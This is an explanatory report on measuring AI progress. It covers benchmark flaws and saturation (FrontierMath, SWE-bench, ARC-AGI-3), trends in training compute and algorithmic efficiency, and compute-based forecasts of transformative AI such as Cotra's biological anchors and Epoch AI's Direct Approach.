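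Errors in FrontierMath were a bigger problem. Epoch AI had originally rechecked a random sample of the problems and found that about 1 in 20 needed correcting, a rate it compared to ImageNet's. In January 2026, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, it discovered that its grader had rejected correct answers to one Tier 4 problem from five versions of OpenAI's models. In May, an AI-assisted review flagged fatal errors in about a third of all FrontierMath problems. The corrected edition, released in June, addressed errors in 42% of the problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026). In Tier 4, it corrected 12 problems and removed 7, leaving 43. If each of those 19 faults caused the grader to reject right answers, someone who solved every problem correctly would have scored only 62% on the original Tier 4.

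In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the corrected set, or 40 of the 41 problems that Epoch AI keeps private. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* rounds this to 98% and describes the benchmark as saturated. The corrections explain little of the rise from 5%. The best model at launch solved two or three problems, and even if all of them were among the 31 sound ones, it solved only 6% to 10% of those. Scores from the two editions still don't belong on the same line, because the change of edition in June 2026 could raise an unchanged model's score by several points.

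SWE-bench has had similar trouble. It gives a model the code of a real program and a bug report from GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The model has to write a fix, which automatic tests then check. SWE-bench Verified is a subset of 500 problems that people had checked. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored about 64% on it in March 2025, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored about 77% that September. In February 2026, the best score among models tested with the same harness was still 76.8%. The models might have stopped improving, or the remaining problems might have been unfair.

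An audit that OpenAI published that month pointed to the second explanation. It covered 138 problems that models often failed, and found that the tests for at least 59.4% of them, about 82 problems or 16% of the whole set, rejected correct solutions. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. Because faulty tests lower scores and leaked problems raise them, no fixed adjustment can recover the true figure. In July 2026 another OpenAI audit undermined SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark of the same kind. OpenAI's judgement is not neutral, since its own models compete on these tests, but Epoch AI also rated SWE-bench Verified as flawed in September.

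### ARC-AGI-3: one model, two scores

The ARC-AGI benchmarks come from ARC Prize, a foundation that tests how well AI systems learn unfamiliar rules. The first two consist of grid puzzles. The third, released in March 2026, consists of simple turn-based games without instructions, so a model has to work out the rules and the goal by playing. The score depends on how many actions the model needs on each level compared with the median for the human players who completed that level. The best models scored below 1% at launch.

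Part of the difficulty came from the harness. In July 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had an official score of only 7.8%, and the company investigated why. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. It also dropped the oldest messages once the record of play exceeded 175,000 characters. OpenAI enabled two settings, one that keeps the reasoning and one that summarises a long record instead of cutting it off (compaction). OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, with about a sixth as much output.

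ARC Prize had chosen a plain harness to compare models from different companies under the same conditions. OpenAI argued that its customers use models with those two settings on and that it trains the models to work that way. François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, partly agreed. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* quotes him as ruling out harnesses built for the benchmark but allowing general settings that every customer can use.

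ARC Prize then tested GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses and published both sets of results together. Its Standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning and uses compaction. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these scores on games that are not public:

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
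|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The effort setting changed the score by as much as 45 points with the Standard harness, but hardly at all with the Provider Adapter. The well-known scores of 62.7% and 99.9% were obtained with different effort settings as well as different harnesses. At maximum effort, the harness alone accounts for a difference of 36 points.

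The Standard scores are the ones to compare when measuring speed. They rose from 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol in July to 62.7% for Astra in September. Comparing the July figure with Astra's 99.9% would count the change of harness as progress in the model. The higher score still indicates what people can get from Astra in normal use. With the Provider Adapter and maximum effort, Astra needed fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of levels. ARC Prize therefore now reports both results. It does not consider the near-perfect score proof of artificial general intelligence, which it defines as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world.

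### What a benchmark's lifespan measures

A benchmark's lifespan is the time from its release until the best models saturate it. ImageNet lasted about seven years, FrontierMath Tier 4 about 14 months, and ARC-AGI-3 about six months if one counts the Provider Adapter score. By the Standard score, ARC-AGI-3 wasn't saturated in September 2026. Stanford HAI observes that models now saturate tests within months that designers expected to remain challenging for years. It is tempting to conclude that AI progress has sped up by the same proportion, but a lifespan depends on two things:

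lifespan = (ability needed to saturate the test − ability of the best models at release) / gain in ability per year

The designers set the numerator of this fraction when they choose the tasks. In the earlier example, where ability grew by one unit a year, models needed 5.9 years to get from 5% to 95%. If the designers had made every task one unit harder, the first score would have been 2% and models would have needed 6.9 years to reach 95%, a year longer at the same rate of progress.

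Designers also find it hard to judge how long a task will remain difficult. ARC Prize expected that even models able to finish its games would need far more actions than people, but Astra's results contradicted this within months. Humanity's Last Exam is a collection of expert-level questions meant to be hard for AI, yet the best score rose from under 10% to 38.3% in a year. Designers can't tell from a low first score whether the questions are far beyond current models or only slightly beyond them. This matters most when nearly all the tasks are about equally hard, because a modest gain in ability can then take models from failing most of them to passing most.

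Shorter benchmark lifespans could thus reflect faster progress, but they could also reflect designers who aim too low or choose tasks of similar difficulty. Telling these explanations apart requires running the same models on both the old test and the new one.

### The 2026 AI Index

The AI Index has grown into a much larger survey. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* (2026), the ninth edition, has nine chapters on subjects including research, medicine and public opinion. Its chapter on technical performance puts 11 benchmarks on one chart by dividing each year's best score by a human score on the same test. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the best models reached 93% and the human experts 81.2%, so the models scored about 115% of the human level.

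Expressing scores as a share of the human level makes it easy to see when models pass people on each test, but it doesn't make scores comparable across tests. The people may be experts on one test and ordinary volunteers on another, and ten points can take far more progress on some tests than on others. The converted scores are also easy to misread. The chapter says performance on SWE-bench Verified rose from about 60% to close to 100% in a year. Those figures appear to be shares of the human level, since the highest raw scores it lists are only about 77%.

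The chapter also follows Arena, a website where users compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. Arena turns the votes into ratings like those of chess players, which have no upper limit and so can't saturate. In March 2026 Anthropic's best model had 1,503 points and OpenAI's had 1,481. Under the usual chess formula, that 22-point gap means Anthropic's model wins about 53% of votes between the two. It would be expected to win about 74% of votes against the best model of early 2023, which had 1,322 points. But Stanford HAI notes that people's preferences don't always match correctness. It also cites a 2025 analysis by Singh and colleagues, which suggests that a high rating may partly reflect adaptation to the site.

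The newest edition says more than the previous one about such weaknesses, including faulty questions and missing information about how companies run their tests. It still takes scores from companies' announcements as well as public leaderboards and assumes that the companies report them accurately, though it acknowledges that some models did worse in independent testing.

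## Training compute and algorithmic efficiency, from 2018

Training compute is the amount of computation a developer uses to train a single model, whereas hardware trends track the computing power for sale. OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* (2018), also known as *AI and Compute*, was an influential early study. It plotted the training compute of well-known models from AlexNet, which won the ImageNet contest in 2012, to AlphaGo Zero in 2017. Training compute grew about 300,000-fold over that period, doubling every 3.4 months, or more than tenfold each year.

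OpenAI measured the compute used to train a single model because it expected this to track capability more closely than the speed of one chip or the size of the largest data centre. It attributed most of the growth to researchers who found ways to use more chips at once and were willing to pay for them. An addendum later extended the data back to 1959. Before 2012, training compute had doubled about every two years, close to Moore's law.

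### Two ways to estimate training compute

The first method counts operations. A language model reads text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and processes them with its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition per token, or two FLOP. Training then works backwards through the network to find out how to change each parameter, which takes about four more. For a model with N parameters and D tokens of training text, the total is therefore

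C ≈ 6 × N × D

GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, and OpenAI trained it on about 300 billion tokens. The formula gives 3.2 × 10²³ FLOP, close to Epoch AI's estimate.

The second method starts from the hardware:

C = number of chips × peak speed per chip × training time × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of their peak speed that the chips reach. OpenAI usually assumed 33% for GPUs. This method helps when a developer reveals how many chips it used and for how long, but doesn't reveal the size of the model.

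Counting operations and working from GPU time give similar estimates of AlexNet's training compute. AlexNet needs 0.75 billion pairs of multiplications and additions to process one image, and its developers ran it 90 times through 1.2 million images. At six operations per pair for training, the total is about 4.9 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. The developers also reported training for five to six days on two GPUs, each with a peak speed of 1.58 × 10¹² operations a second. At 33% utilisation, the total is about 5.0 × 10¹⁷ FLOP.

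The agreement is rarely so close, and OpenAI aimed only to be right within a factor of two or three. It knew that the commercial version of Google's translation system had needed between 10 and 100 times as much compute as the version whose compute it could calculate, so it multiplied that figure by 32, the approximate geometric mean. Errors of this size have little effect on a long trend. If the figure for AlphaGo Zero were three times too high or too low, the doubling time would still be between about 3.1 and 3.7 months. Errors matter much more over a single year, when a threefold error could make fivefold growth look like anything from 1.7-fold to 15-fold.

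### Why the growth estimates differ

In *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (2022), Sevilla, Heim and colleagues collected data on 123 milestone systems, compared with the 15 behind OpenAI's trend. They divided the history into periods before and after the start of deep learning, the use of neural networks with many layers. They also fitted a separate trend to unusually large models from late 2015 onward, starting with the Go program AlphaGo.

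| Models | Period | Doubling time in months (interval) | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1952 to 2010 | 21.3 (17.0 to 29.3) | 1.5× |
| Regular-scale | 2010 to 2022 | 5.7 (4.3 to 9.0) | 4.3× |
| Large-scale | September 2015 to 2022 | 9.9 (7.7 to 17.1) | 2.3× |

The large models started two to three orders of magnitude above the rest because big companies had begun to pay for much longer and larger training runs. OpenAI's sample began with ordinary research models and ended with one of these large models, so a single line through it included the jump between the two trends and made growth look faster. A 2021 analysis by Lyzhov started after the jump and made growth look slower, with a doubling time of more than two years. GPT-3 had needed only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero, whereas at OpenAI's earlier pace it would have used roughly 500 times as much.

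Combining the two trends can't be the whole explanation, because Sevilla and colleagues still found a doubling time of 5.6 months when they fitted a single trend line to all 98 of their models from 2010 to 2022. OpenAI's choice of 15 headline systems probably also mattered. Sevilla and colleagues first drew the boundary between regular and large models by intuition, then justified it with a statistical test, and they were not confident in the distinction.

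"Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning" (2022) also warned that the slower growth it found for the largest models might be noise, because it was based on only 16 systems. Later data support that warning, at least for language models. Epoch AI now estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown 5× a year since 2020, which is about twice the 2022 estimate for large models but less than half the yearly factor in OpenAI's 2018 study.

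### More money and better chips

Developers can increase training compute by spending more or by getting more computation for each dollar:

growth in compute = growth in spending × growth in price-performance

According to Epoch AI, the cost of training frontier models has risen 3.5× a year. Chip performance per dollar has improved 1.49× a year, and multiplying the two rates gives 5.2× yearly growth in training compute, close to the observed 5×. On a logarithmic scale, spending accounts for about three-quarters of the growth. If budgets stopped rising, compute per model would grow only as fast as chip performance per dollar, unless developers ran their chips for longer or more efficiently.

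The close match is partly luck, because the price-performance figure starts in 2023 and the training-compute figure in 2020. But the mismatch doesn't affect the result much, as the product would be 4.9× with the improvement of about 39% a year that Epoch AI found for AI chips in its older hardware study.

### Algorithmic efficiency and effective compute

Developers also learn to do more with the same compute. Algorithmic efficiency measures how little training compute is needed to reach a fixed level of performance. If a new method reaches a certain test score with a tenth of the operations, efficiency has risen tenfold. Researchers combine this gain with the growth in hardware to calculate effective compute:

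effective compute = physical compute × efficiency gain

A developer who uses five times as many operations, with methods three times as efficient, has 15 times the effective compute. Getting the same result with the old methods would take 15 times the original number of operations.

In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) took public code for image-recognition networks published between 2012 and 2019 and trained each network until it matched AlexNet, which got 79.1% of ImageNet pictures right within five guesses. They calculated training compute by multiplying the operations per image by the number of images and the number of passes through the dataset. EfficientNet, from 2019, needed 1/44 of AlexNet's compute because it learned in 1/22 as many passes and each pass took half as many operations. Efficiency had doubled every 16 months, a 44-fold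 gain over seven years, compared with the 11-fold gain that Moore's law would have brought.

The result was sensitive to small choices. Lowering the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the parameters) smoothly instead of in steps often raised the measured efficiency of newer networks by a factor of two to four. AlexNet had almost reached its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the training data, and if its developers had stopped there, the measured gain would have been 30-fold. The rate of improvement also varied across tasks, with efficiency in machine translation rising 61-fold in three years.

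Hernandez and Brown then multiplied the 300,000-fold rise in compute by the 25-fold efficiency gain up to 2018 to estimate a 7.5-million-fold rise in effective compute. They called this estimate more speculative than their other results. It assumes that the efficiency gain measured on small image models also applies to the largest training runs of 2018, most of which did not involve ImageNet.

For language models, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, estimated efficiency from published results without retraining the models. They used 231 models from 2012 to 2023, compared by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. Earlier research had shown how prediction errors shrink as developers add parameters and training text. Ho and colleagues fitted a version of this relationship in which each parameter and each token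 becomes more useful every year:

L = A / (N × e^(at))^α + B / (D × e^(bt))^β

L is the prediction error, t is time in years, and a and b are the yearly rates at which parameters (N) and data (D) become more effective. A, B, α and β describe how quickly the error falls as models and datasets grow. Because compute is proportional to N × D, effective compute grows at the rate a + b when physical resources stay the same.

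One study found that the compute needed to reach a given perplexity halved every 8.4 months (95% interval: 4.5 to 14.3 months), an efficiency gain of about 2.7× a year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the same study's result as roughly 2× to 6× a year. Extra physical compute improved language models more over the period than better algorithms did. The estimate covers only pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, and omits later training and better ways of using a finished model.

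### The gain depends on the size of the training run

These studies assume that the efficiency gain is the same for small and large training runs. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tested this assumption in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). They defined the gain as a function of compute, f(C), such that a new method using C / f(C) operations performs as well as an old method using C. They removed improvements from a small modern language model, one by one and together, and measured how much extra compute it needed to make up for the removals.

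The improvements they tested reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of 10 in total, and they estimated that others described in the literature reduced it by less than another factor of 10. Together that is a gain of under 100, whereas the 2024 study implies a gain of about 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. Most of the difference seems to come from two changes that help more as training runs grow. One was the move from LSTMs, an older type of network that reads text one step at a time, to transformers, the design behind today's language models. A transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than an LSTM to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times less to reach a more demanding level. The other was a better balance between the number of parameters and the amount of training text.

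With these effects included, Gundlach and colleagues could account for a 3,360-fold gain by 2023, and the two changes made up 88% of it on a logarithmic scale. Their estimate for large models is an extrapolation, since their biggest model had only 29 million parameters. If they are right, part of the measured yearly progress came from growth in training compute, and a laboratory that kept training small models would have gained far less from the same inventions.

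The usual way to separate the contributions of algorithms and compute is to credit better algorithms with any gains that extra hardware cannot explain. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares this to the way economists estimate productivity. But if the best algorithms help only in large training runs, the two contributions can't be separated so neatly. In an extreme version of this case, better algorithms eventually stop raising capability unless compute grows too.

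Estimates of effective compute also depend heavily on the efficiency figure used. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) gives a deliberately cautious estimate of about 10× a year. Multiplying Epoch AI's figure of 5× a year for physical compute by an efficiency gain of 2.7× gives about 13×, while using the 6× gain found in a newer study gives 30×. After five years, growth at these last two rates would differ by a factor of more than 50.

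### Progress at the frontier and catching up

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) derived the 6× figure in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* from capability scores that combine results from many benchmarks. They first estimated how much extra compute alone raises the score by comparing models within families that a developer had trained in the same way at different sizes. They attributed the rest of the improvement among frontier models to algorithms. Only three families, all versions of Meta's Llama, had enough data. These suggested yearly gains of 5×, 4× and 20×, with a full range of 1× to 50×.

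That method estimates how much algorithmic improvements contribute to the best models. This differs from what researchers call catch-up progress, which is how quickly developers can reproduce an old level of capability with less compute. Catching up is usually easier because developers know that the goal is achievable and often roughly how others reached it. They can also train a small model on the answers of a larger one, a technique called distillation.

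Two models from the Chinese company Alibaba show how quickly this can happen. Qwen2.5-72B has 72 billion parameters and was trained on 18 trillion tokens, which took 7.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP by the 6ND formula. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out seven and a half months later and did better on most tests. It uses only about 3.3 billion of its 30 billion parameters for each token, so training it on 36 trillion tokens took 7 × 10²³ FLOP, about one-eleventh as much. However, Alibaba used larger models to help train it, and the formula doesn't count their compute.

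*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) estimates that training compute at the frontier grew nearly 5,000-fold over its sample period, while algorithmic improvements shared across the industry raised efficiency only 7.5-fold. It also estimates that the compute needed for modest levels of capability fell by up to 8,000-fold over the same period, partly because of techniques particular to one developer or one model.

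Researchers measure catch-up progress by picking a capability level, finding each model that reached it with less compute than any before, and fitting a line. Ho and colleagues did this for ten capability bands as a check on their main result and found compute savings of between 2× and 400× a year, with a median of 10×. They considered the method unreliable because each band held few models. Another analysis from late 2025 applied it to models released between 2023 and 2025, using an average of ten benchmarks. The median saving was 16× a year, and an average weighted toward levels with more data was close to 60×. *The Closing Window* (2026), on how governments might restrict dangerous training runs, gives the range of published estimates as 3× to 60× a year.

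| Estimate | Fixed level | Saving in compute per year |
|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | AlexNet's accuracy on images | 1.7× |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Perplexity of language models | 2.7× |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025, main method | Combined benchmark score, frontier models | 6× |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025, direct check | Bands of the same score | 10× (median) |
| Catch-up analysis of late 2025 | Levels of a ten-benchmark average | 16× (median) to about 60× (average) |

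Critics objected that a few inefficient models produce the highest figure. If the first model to reach some level used far more compute than it needed, the next model of ordinary efficiency looks like a breakthrough. In the late-2025 analysis, Grok 3 was the first model to reach the level with the highest figure, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached it about a week later with an estimated tenth of the compute. Ho and colleagues describe a similar problem. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the training compute. Extrapolated over a year, that would be an efficiency gain of 5¹², or more than 200 million-fold.

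The objection accounts for only part of the high estimate. Without Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B, the two models critics named, the average fell from 57× to 44× and the median stayed at 16×. A more serious weakness is that the estimates range from about 2× to 30,000× a year, depending on the capability level. Developers may also have prepared newer models more closely for the benchmarks, and many of these models do extra computation while answering, which the training figure omits. The evidence suggests that catch-up progress is well above 3× a year, but doesn't determine whether it is nearer 10× or 60×.

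### Why training compute became a weaker gauge

Until about 2024, a model's training compute was a fair guide to its capability, because developers put most of their effort into larger pre-training runs. It is a less reliable guide for reasoning models, which get much of their ability from later training on problems with checkable answers and improve further when they use more compute to answer. Figures for training compute don't include the cost of running a model. In late 2024 OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task to run its o3 model in a high-compute setting on the ARC-AGI puzzles, according to Gundlach and colleagues.

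A better model can therefore come from a smaller training run. GPT-5 probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released six months earlier, yet it scored higher on the combined scale of Ho and colleagues by about as much as the frontier typically gains in a year.

The figure for one training run also leaves out experiments, failed attempts and the compute used to generate training data. Epoch AI reported in March 2026 that final training runs account for only a minority of companies' spending on R&D compute (*Our latest work*). OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D compute in 2024, according to Epoch AI, but doesn't reveal how it divided the money between training and research.

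No training compute estimates have been published for the leading closed models of 2026, such as GPT-6 Astra, because their developers disclose neither the number of parameters nor the length of training. Epoch AI reports a 10,000-fold rise in training compute since 2020, which equals 5.7 years of growth at 5× a year. Both numbers are rounded, but they suggest that the trend covers models up to around the end of 2025 and provides little information about the newest ones.

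One alternative is to track all the compute a company has. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* estimates that OpenAI's total grew from the equivalent of 103,000 H100 chips in 2023 to 386,000 in 2024 and 1.7 million in 2025, a roughly 17-fold rise. The total includes chips used for experiments and for running reasoning models, but also chips that serve customers, so it can grow because a product is popular.

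### The falling price of a fixed capability

Efficiency can also be measured by the price of reaching a fixed benchmark score, which falls 5- to 10-fold a year. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach and colleagues tried to separate the effect of better algorithms from the other causes of this fall. They looked at open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, so competition keeps prices close to the cost of the hardware. After dividing out hardware improvements, they found a gain of about 3× a year. This is similar to the 2.7× for pre-training, but it applies to the compute used to answer questions.

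The cost of reaching a given score on GPQA Diamond fell 31-fold a year in the highest range of scores and 1.7-fold in the lowest. Meanwhile, the cost of running frontier models rose 3- to 18-fold a year because they were larger and reasoned for longer. With the cost of running the test held constant, scores on GPQA Diamond improved only about half as fast.

Price falls can also overstate algorithmic progress because developers can train a small model for longer than is efficient so that it is cheaper to run. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites an estimate that 10 to 100 times as much training compute can cut the compute needed for answers about tenfold. The customer's price then falls even though training costs more.

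Researchers disagree about whether the price of a completed task is still falling. Emberson and Roodman estimated in 2026 that it had dropped about 13-fold a year since 2023. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, found that the price per token, adjusted for capability, fell by about 40% a year between January 2025 and July 2026, with no measurable fall in the last six months of that period. Zhu did not establish any fall in the price per completed task, but concluded that the data could not test the 13-fold estimate, because they covered only 14 of the 87 models behind it and applied token counts from mid-2026 to earlier months. Emberson and Roodman tracked the cheapest way to reach a given result, while Zhu's index covers the whole range of models on sale, including many that a buyer looking for the lowest price would never choose.

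## Forecasts from compute and benchmark trends, 2018 to 2024

Once researchers had measured how fast training compute was growing, some used the trend to predict when AI would reach a given level of capability. They estimated how much compute that level would require and extended the trend to that amount. Others extended trends in benchmark scores. A compute forecast can cover AI far beyond today's systems, but it depends on a guess about how much compute that AI would need. A benchmark forecast predicts less but can be checked within a year or two.

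### How much computation would transformative AI need?

The best-known forecast based on compute came from Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy. In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, Cotra (2020) estimated when someone could afford to train transformative AI (TAI), AI that would change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. Her "anchors" are quantities from biology that might indicate how much compute that training would require.

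Most of her estimates start from the human brain, which she put at about 10¹⁵ operations a second. She assumed that an artificial network would need ten times as many, since current designs seemed less refined. From the ratio of computation to parameters in existing networks, she then estimated that such a model would have about 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, slightly fewer than the brain has synapses. The compute needed for training is

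training compute = F × H × K × P^α

F is the number of operations the model performs per subjective second, which is the part of its work that corresponds to one second of human thought. P is the number of parameters. K × P^α is the number of training examples, with α around 0.8, so a model ten times as large needs about six times as many examples. H is the effective horizon, the number of subjective seconds the model must act before it gets one useful piece of feedback.

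The training compute required depends heavily on the horizon. A model that writes replies to customers can learn from each word or short conversation, but a model that has to learn new skills the way people do might need months of experience before anyone can tell how well it learned. Going from a one-minute horizon to a one-week horizon multiplies the training compute by about 10,000. Cotra considered anything from one second to several years plausible and called the horizon her biggest source of uncertainty. Her median estimates for brain-like networks ran from about 10³¹ FLOP with short horizons to 10³⁸ with long ones.

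She gave each way of estimating the requirement a probability:

| Hypothesis | Basis for the estimate | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Computation in one human brain while a child grows up | 5% |
| Short horizon | Brain-like network, feedback within seconds or minutes | 20% |
| Genome | As many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10% |
| Medium horizon | Brain-like network, feedback after hours or days | 30% |
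| Long horizon | Brain-like network, feedback after months or years | 15% |
| Evolution | Computation in all animal brains over evolutionary history | 10% |
| None of these | More than the evolution estimate | 10% |

Cotra also lowered the probability of small compute requirements. AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft II, had used about 10²³ FLOP at a cost of around $1 million. She reasoned that if that much were enough for TAI, some company would probably have built TAI already, so she ruled out anything smaller and discounted values up to 10²⁷. She also took AlphaStar as evidence that the evolution estimate was too high. By her figures, animal brains collectively performed about 3 × 10²⁴ operations a second, so AlphaStar's whole training run equalled a fraction of a second of evolution. If the estimate were right, AlphaStar should have been only about as capable as the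 earliest jellyfish-like animals.

### From a requirement to a date

If hardware prices, budgets and algorithmic efficiency all follow steady trends, the wait for affordable TAI is

years = log₁₀(required compute / affordable compute) / (h + s + e)

where h, s and e are the yearly gains from hardware, spending and algorithmic efficiency in orders of magnitude. Cotra expected the price of computation to halve about every 2.5 years, which makes h 0.12. She had spending double every two years after 2025, up to 1% of the largest economy's output, so s is 0.15. Her efficiency growth of roughly 30% a year makes e 0.11.

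Suppose that developers could afford 10²⁴ FLOP in 2020 and that TAI needs 10³⁴ with 2020 algorithms, a gap of ten orders of magnitude. At Cotra's rates the wait is 10 / 0.38, or 26 years. Doubling e raises the yearly factor from 1.3 to 1.69:

| Efficiency growth per year | Wait | Date |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3× | 26 years | 2046 |
| 1.69× (e doubled) | 20 years | 2040 |
| 3× | 13 years | 2033 |

Cotra did this calculation for her whole range of requirements. The probability that TAI is affordable by a given year is the share of the range below the amount affordable that year. *Biological Anchors*, an Astral Codex Ten blog essay on the report, gives the results as 10% by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

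Efficiency was the weakest input. Cotra's main source was Hernandez and Brown's figure of 1.7× a year for image recognition. She used a slower rate because researchers can optimise directly for a narrow image test, but not for a transformative task that nobody has yet achieved. In the example above, that adjustment alone delays the date by six years. She wrote that she had spent less time on this input than on any other.

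Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) uses a 2025 review by John Crox to compare the inputs to Cotra's forecast with later data. Cotra was close on spending and hardware prices but not on efficiency, which had grown about 3× a year. With longer training runs included, effective compute grew 10.7× a year. Crox put the newer figures into Tom Davidson's 2023 extension of Cotra's model, which also allows for AI speeding up AI research, and the forecast date moved from 2043 to 2030.

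Keeping only the middle anchor would barely change Cotra's median forecast, because the high and low anchors cancel out. Astral Codex Ten concludes from this that the choice of anchors hardly mattered, but at Cotra's growth rates, a requirement of 10³⁸ FLOP would be met 18 years later than one of 10³¹. Marius Hobbhahn, another critic, pointed out that Cotra had entered hardware and efficiency trends as single values instead of ranges, which made the forecast look more certain than it was.

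### The Direct Approach

Epoch AI's Direct Approach (2023) estimates the compute requirement from how much text an expert would have to read to tell a model's work from a human's, rather than from a comparison to the brain. If a model could write whole scientific papers that experts couldn't distinguish from real ones, it could presumably do much of a scientist's work.

Epoch AI connected this test to compute through a scaling law, the relationship between prediction error, parameters (N) and training text (D) that Ho and colleagues also built on:

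L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

E is the part of the error that no model can remove, because text is never fully predictable. The rest of the error lets a judge tell a model from a human. The smaller this remaining error is, the more text the judge needs, so passing as human over ten times as much text requires cutting it to about a tenth. With Epoch AI's central values for α (0.34) and β (0.28), and the best split between parameters and training text, this takes about three million times as much compute.

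The required length of text therefore matters a great deal, but it is unknown. A typical scientific paper has about 5,600 tokens. Epoch AI's 80% interval for the amount of text that must pass ran from 2,000 to 222,000 tokens, which alone corresponds to a range of 13 orders of magnitude in compute. People also need more text than an ideal judge to spot fakes. Epoch AI's staff guessed that they need about 53 times as much, a figure Epoch AI called perhaps the most subjective in the model.

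Epoch AI treated the resulting requirement as a soft upper limit, because there may be ways to automate research that take less compute than imitating human writing. It moved its estimates closer to 10²⁵ FLOP, the size of the largest training run at the time, so that 10³² became 10³⁰. It extended the same three trends as Cotra, starting from a training budget of $61 million at 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar, which buys 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about the size of GPT-4's training run. Efficiency grew roughly 2.5× a year, or 0.4 orders of magnitude, before an adjustment for the difference between image recognition and transformative tasks.

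The model's median date was 2029, with a 10% chance by 2025 and a 90% chance by 2084. Epoch AI warned that these were not its overall views. The median was 23 years earlier than Cotra's, although both models extended the same kinds of trends.

Extrapolating inputs did not settle a date. Better measurements could have corrected Cotra's efficiency figure, but no measurement shows how much compute TAI needs. Even at growth of 10.7× a year, seven orders of magnitude of uncertainty about that requirement leave the date uncertain by about seven years. The corrected date of 2030 does not prove the method right, because so far it agrees only with other people's forecasts. In *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Karnofsky accepted most of the specific criticisms of Cotra's report but still found it useful for setting rough limits on when TAI might arrive.

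### Steinhardt's forecasting contest

In August 2021 the Berkeley researcher Jacob Steinhardt commissioned a contest on Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate forecasts. Participants predicted the best score on four benchmarks on 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025. MATH consists of competition mathematics problems, MMLU of multiple-choice exam questions, and Something Something v2 of short videos to classify. The fourth benchmark used CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures, altered to fool the program. The first results came in June 2022:

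| Benchmark | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Something Something v2 | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| CIFAR-10, altered pictures | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The outcomes for MATH and MMLU fell outside the forecasters' 90% intervals. MATH was the bigger surprise. The best score was 6.9% when the contest began, and forecasters did not expect it to pass 50% until 2025. Steinhardt had thought even that forecast was surprisingly fast.

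The size of the forecast error depended partly on luck. Google published the result of 50.3%, from a language model called Minerva, on the day the forecasts resolved. If Google had published it a day later, the record would have been about 7% and the forecast would have been too high. But Minerva reached the level forecast for 2025 about three years early, so the timing of its release explains only part of the error.

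The S-shape of benchmark scores cannot explain why progress exceeded the forecast. Converting scores to log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), straightens the curve, and on this scale the actual gain was still 2.61, nearly four times the 0.67 that forecasters expected.

A better explanation is that the early scores came from only a few tests of simple methods. "Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset" found that accuracy rose very slowly with model size and concluded that substantial progress would need better algorithms. Minerva's developers trained it further on 26 billion tokens of mathematical text, had it write out its reasoning, and took the most common answer from many attempts at each problem. Earlier tests on MATH had not combined these methods. Forecasters who extended the old trend were in effect predicting that nobody would do so within a year.

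Weak incentives may have contributed. The prizes came to about $20 per participant for each question, and Hypermind limited how wide a forecast could be. But Steinhardt also paid Samotsvety, a group with a strong forecasting record, about $2,500 for a forecast with no such limit, and Minerva's score was around the 75th percentile of the group's forecast for 2026.

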